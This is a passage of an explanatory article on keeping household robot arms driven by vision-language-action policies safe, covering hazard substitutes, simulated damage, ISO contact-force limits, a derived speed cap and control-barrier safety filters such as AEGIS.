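Learning by trial and error on a real robot isn't an option for such hazards. SafeVLA trained for 15 million steps on its simpler tasks, which would take 174 days on a real robot at one step a second, and its starting policy broke a rule more than ten times per episode. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that a robot's unsafe exploration has physical consequences, unlike a language model's bad answers. Deliberate demonstrations on real people aren't an option either.

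Researchers could replace the dangerous part and keep the robot's movement real:

| Hazard | Substitute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a person | A padded dummy hand mounted on a force sensor | A real person flinches, pulls away or moves into the arm's path |
| Hot liquid | Cool coloured water, with every spill near the dummy labelled as a burn | Steam, and how fast a drink cools |
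| Blade | A blunt replica of the same shape and weight, with ink along the edge | How a sharp edge catches and sinks in |

Simulation can cover some of the rest. The OopsieVerse simulator calculates damage from contact forces, temperature changes and liquids. Each object has a health score from 0 to 100, and a task counts as safely completed only if every score stays above 95.

Someone has to decide which force sensor readings count as harm. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets limits for contact between robots and people. According to Fan and colleagues, it allows twice as much force in a brief impact as in sustained pressing. They based their own 200-newton limit on the specification, but they use it as an approximate limit for simulated contact of any kind, and they warn that their limits are not a safety certification.

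A force limit also implies a speed limit. Suppose a moving arm traps a hand against a table and the hand absorbs all of the arm's energy like a spring. Setting the energy of the arm, ½mv², equal to the energy in the spring, F²/2k, gives

v = F / √(mk)

where m is the arm's moving mass, k is the stiffness of the hand and F is the largest force allowed. If the mass is 5 kilograms and the hand gives way by 1 millimetre for every 75 newtons, a 200-newton limit allows about 0.33 metres a second. At 1 metre a second, the force would be about 610 newtons.

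### Limits in the controller

The calculation above used no recordings of injuries. An engineer could program the speed limit into the arm's controller, below the learned policy, and the arm would stay within it whatever speed the policy commanded. On this view, safety limits don't belong in the training data. Hu and colleagues argue similarly against SafeVLA, which they say treats safety as a soft objective, so the robot's behaviour in unfamiliar situations still depends on how well the network generalises. They add that retraining is expensive and that safe real-world data is hard to collect.

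Factories already work this way. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed the content of ISO/TS 15066, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. Its two main ways of letting robots work near people without guiding them by hand are:

- **Speed and separation monitoring:** the robot slows or stops as a person approaches.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch a person, but only gently enough to stay within the limits.

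According to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, the revised standard also divides robots into two classes by mass, force and speed. The American standards body ANSI lists a test for the maximum force of Class I robots among the main changes. But ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard, excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach, so it probably wouldn't cover a robot that carries cups around someone's kitchen.

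Separation monitoring may also be impractical in a kitchen. If a person walks at 1.5 metres a second towards an arm moving at 1 metre a second, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to notice and 0.3 seconds to stop, the person covers 60 centimetres in that time and the arm about 25. The robot therefore has to start reacting when they are about 85 centimetres apart, and two people sharing a counter are often closer than that.

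Hu and colleagues' own filter, AEGIS, is the best evidence that hard limits can work with a learned policy. A vision-language model identifies the object that the robot is most likely to hit, and depth cameras locate it. AEGIS then encloses the object and the gripper in ellipsoids and uses a control barrier function to make the smallest change to each command that keeps them apart. It needs no retraining and no recorded collisions. On SafeLIBERO, it raised the share of π0.5's episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. The policy's success rate also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because it avoided knocking over obstacles that would then have hidden the target.

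AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper won't hit the obstacle, yet 31% of episodes had a collision. The proof assumes the program has found the right object and enclosed all of it, and it doesn't cover the rest of the arm. *VLPSA* (2026) extends protection to the whole arm and the object it is holding. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) finds obstacles from the policy's attention, meaning the parts of the image the network weights most, and adds moving obstacles to the benchmark.

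The filter also lowered π0.5's success rate on SafeLIBERO's longest tasks, from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle could leave the arm in positions that were rare in the training data, such as higher above the table, where the policy sometimes behaved erratically. They recommend collecting training data from such positions. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method that instead steers the arm through a series of points around the obstacle and back to its route before the policy takes over again.

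Hard limits work best for hazards that an engineer can describe in terms of speed, force or distance:

| Hazard | What a fixed limit can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A blunt blow | Cap the speed | The robot may be too slow to be useful |
| Pressing on a trapped hand | Cap the force | The arm may need to release the hand as well as stop |
| Touching someone with a knife | Very little | The robot has to recognise the blade and keep it away |
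| Spilling a hot drink | Cap the tilt and acceleration | The robot has to know that the cup is full and hot |
| Crushing an egg | Very little, if other tasks need a firm grip | The right force depends on the object |
| Leaving a knife at the edge of a table | Nothing | Every movement may be slow and gentle |

A force cap fails with knives because the damage depends on pressure, the force divided by the area it acts on. A force of 200 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of a palm produces 20 newtons per square centimetre. A force of 5 newtons on a blade edge 2 centimetres long and a tenth of a millimetre wide produces 250 newtons per square centimetre, and a robot might need more than 5 newtons to slice a carrot.

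For the last four rows, the controller needs information about what the robot is holding and what is nearby. Much of this doesn't require recordings of accidents. For example, someone can label a photograph of a knife with the distance the blade should keep from people, and the controller can then enforce it. It is harder to write down how far a drink splashes when the arm brakes, or how a wet glass starts to slip, so a robot would learn more about these from a few hundred spills of cool water.
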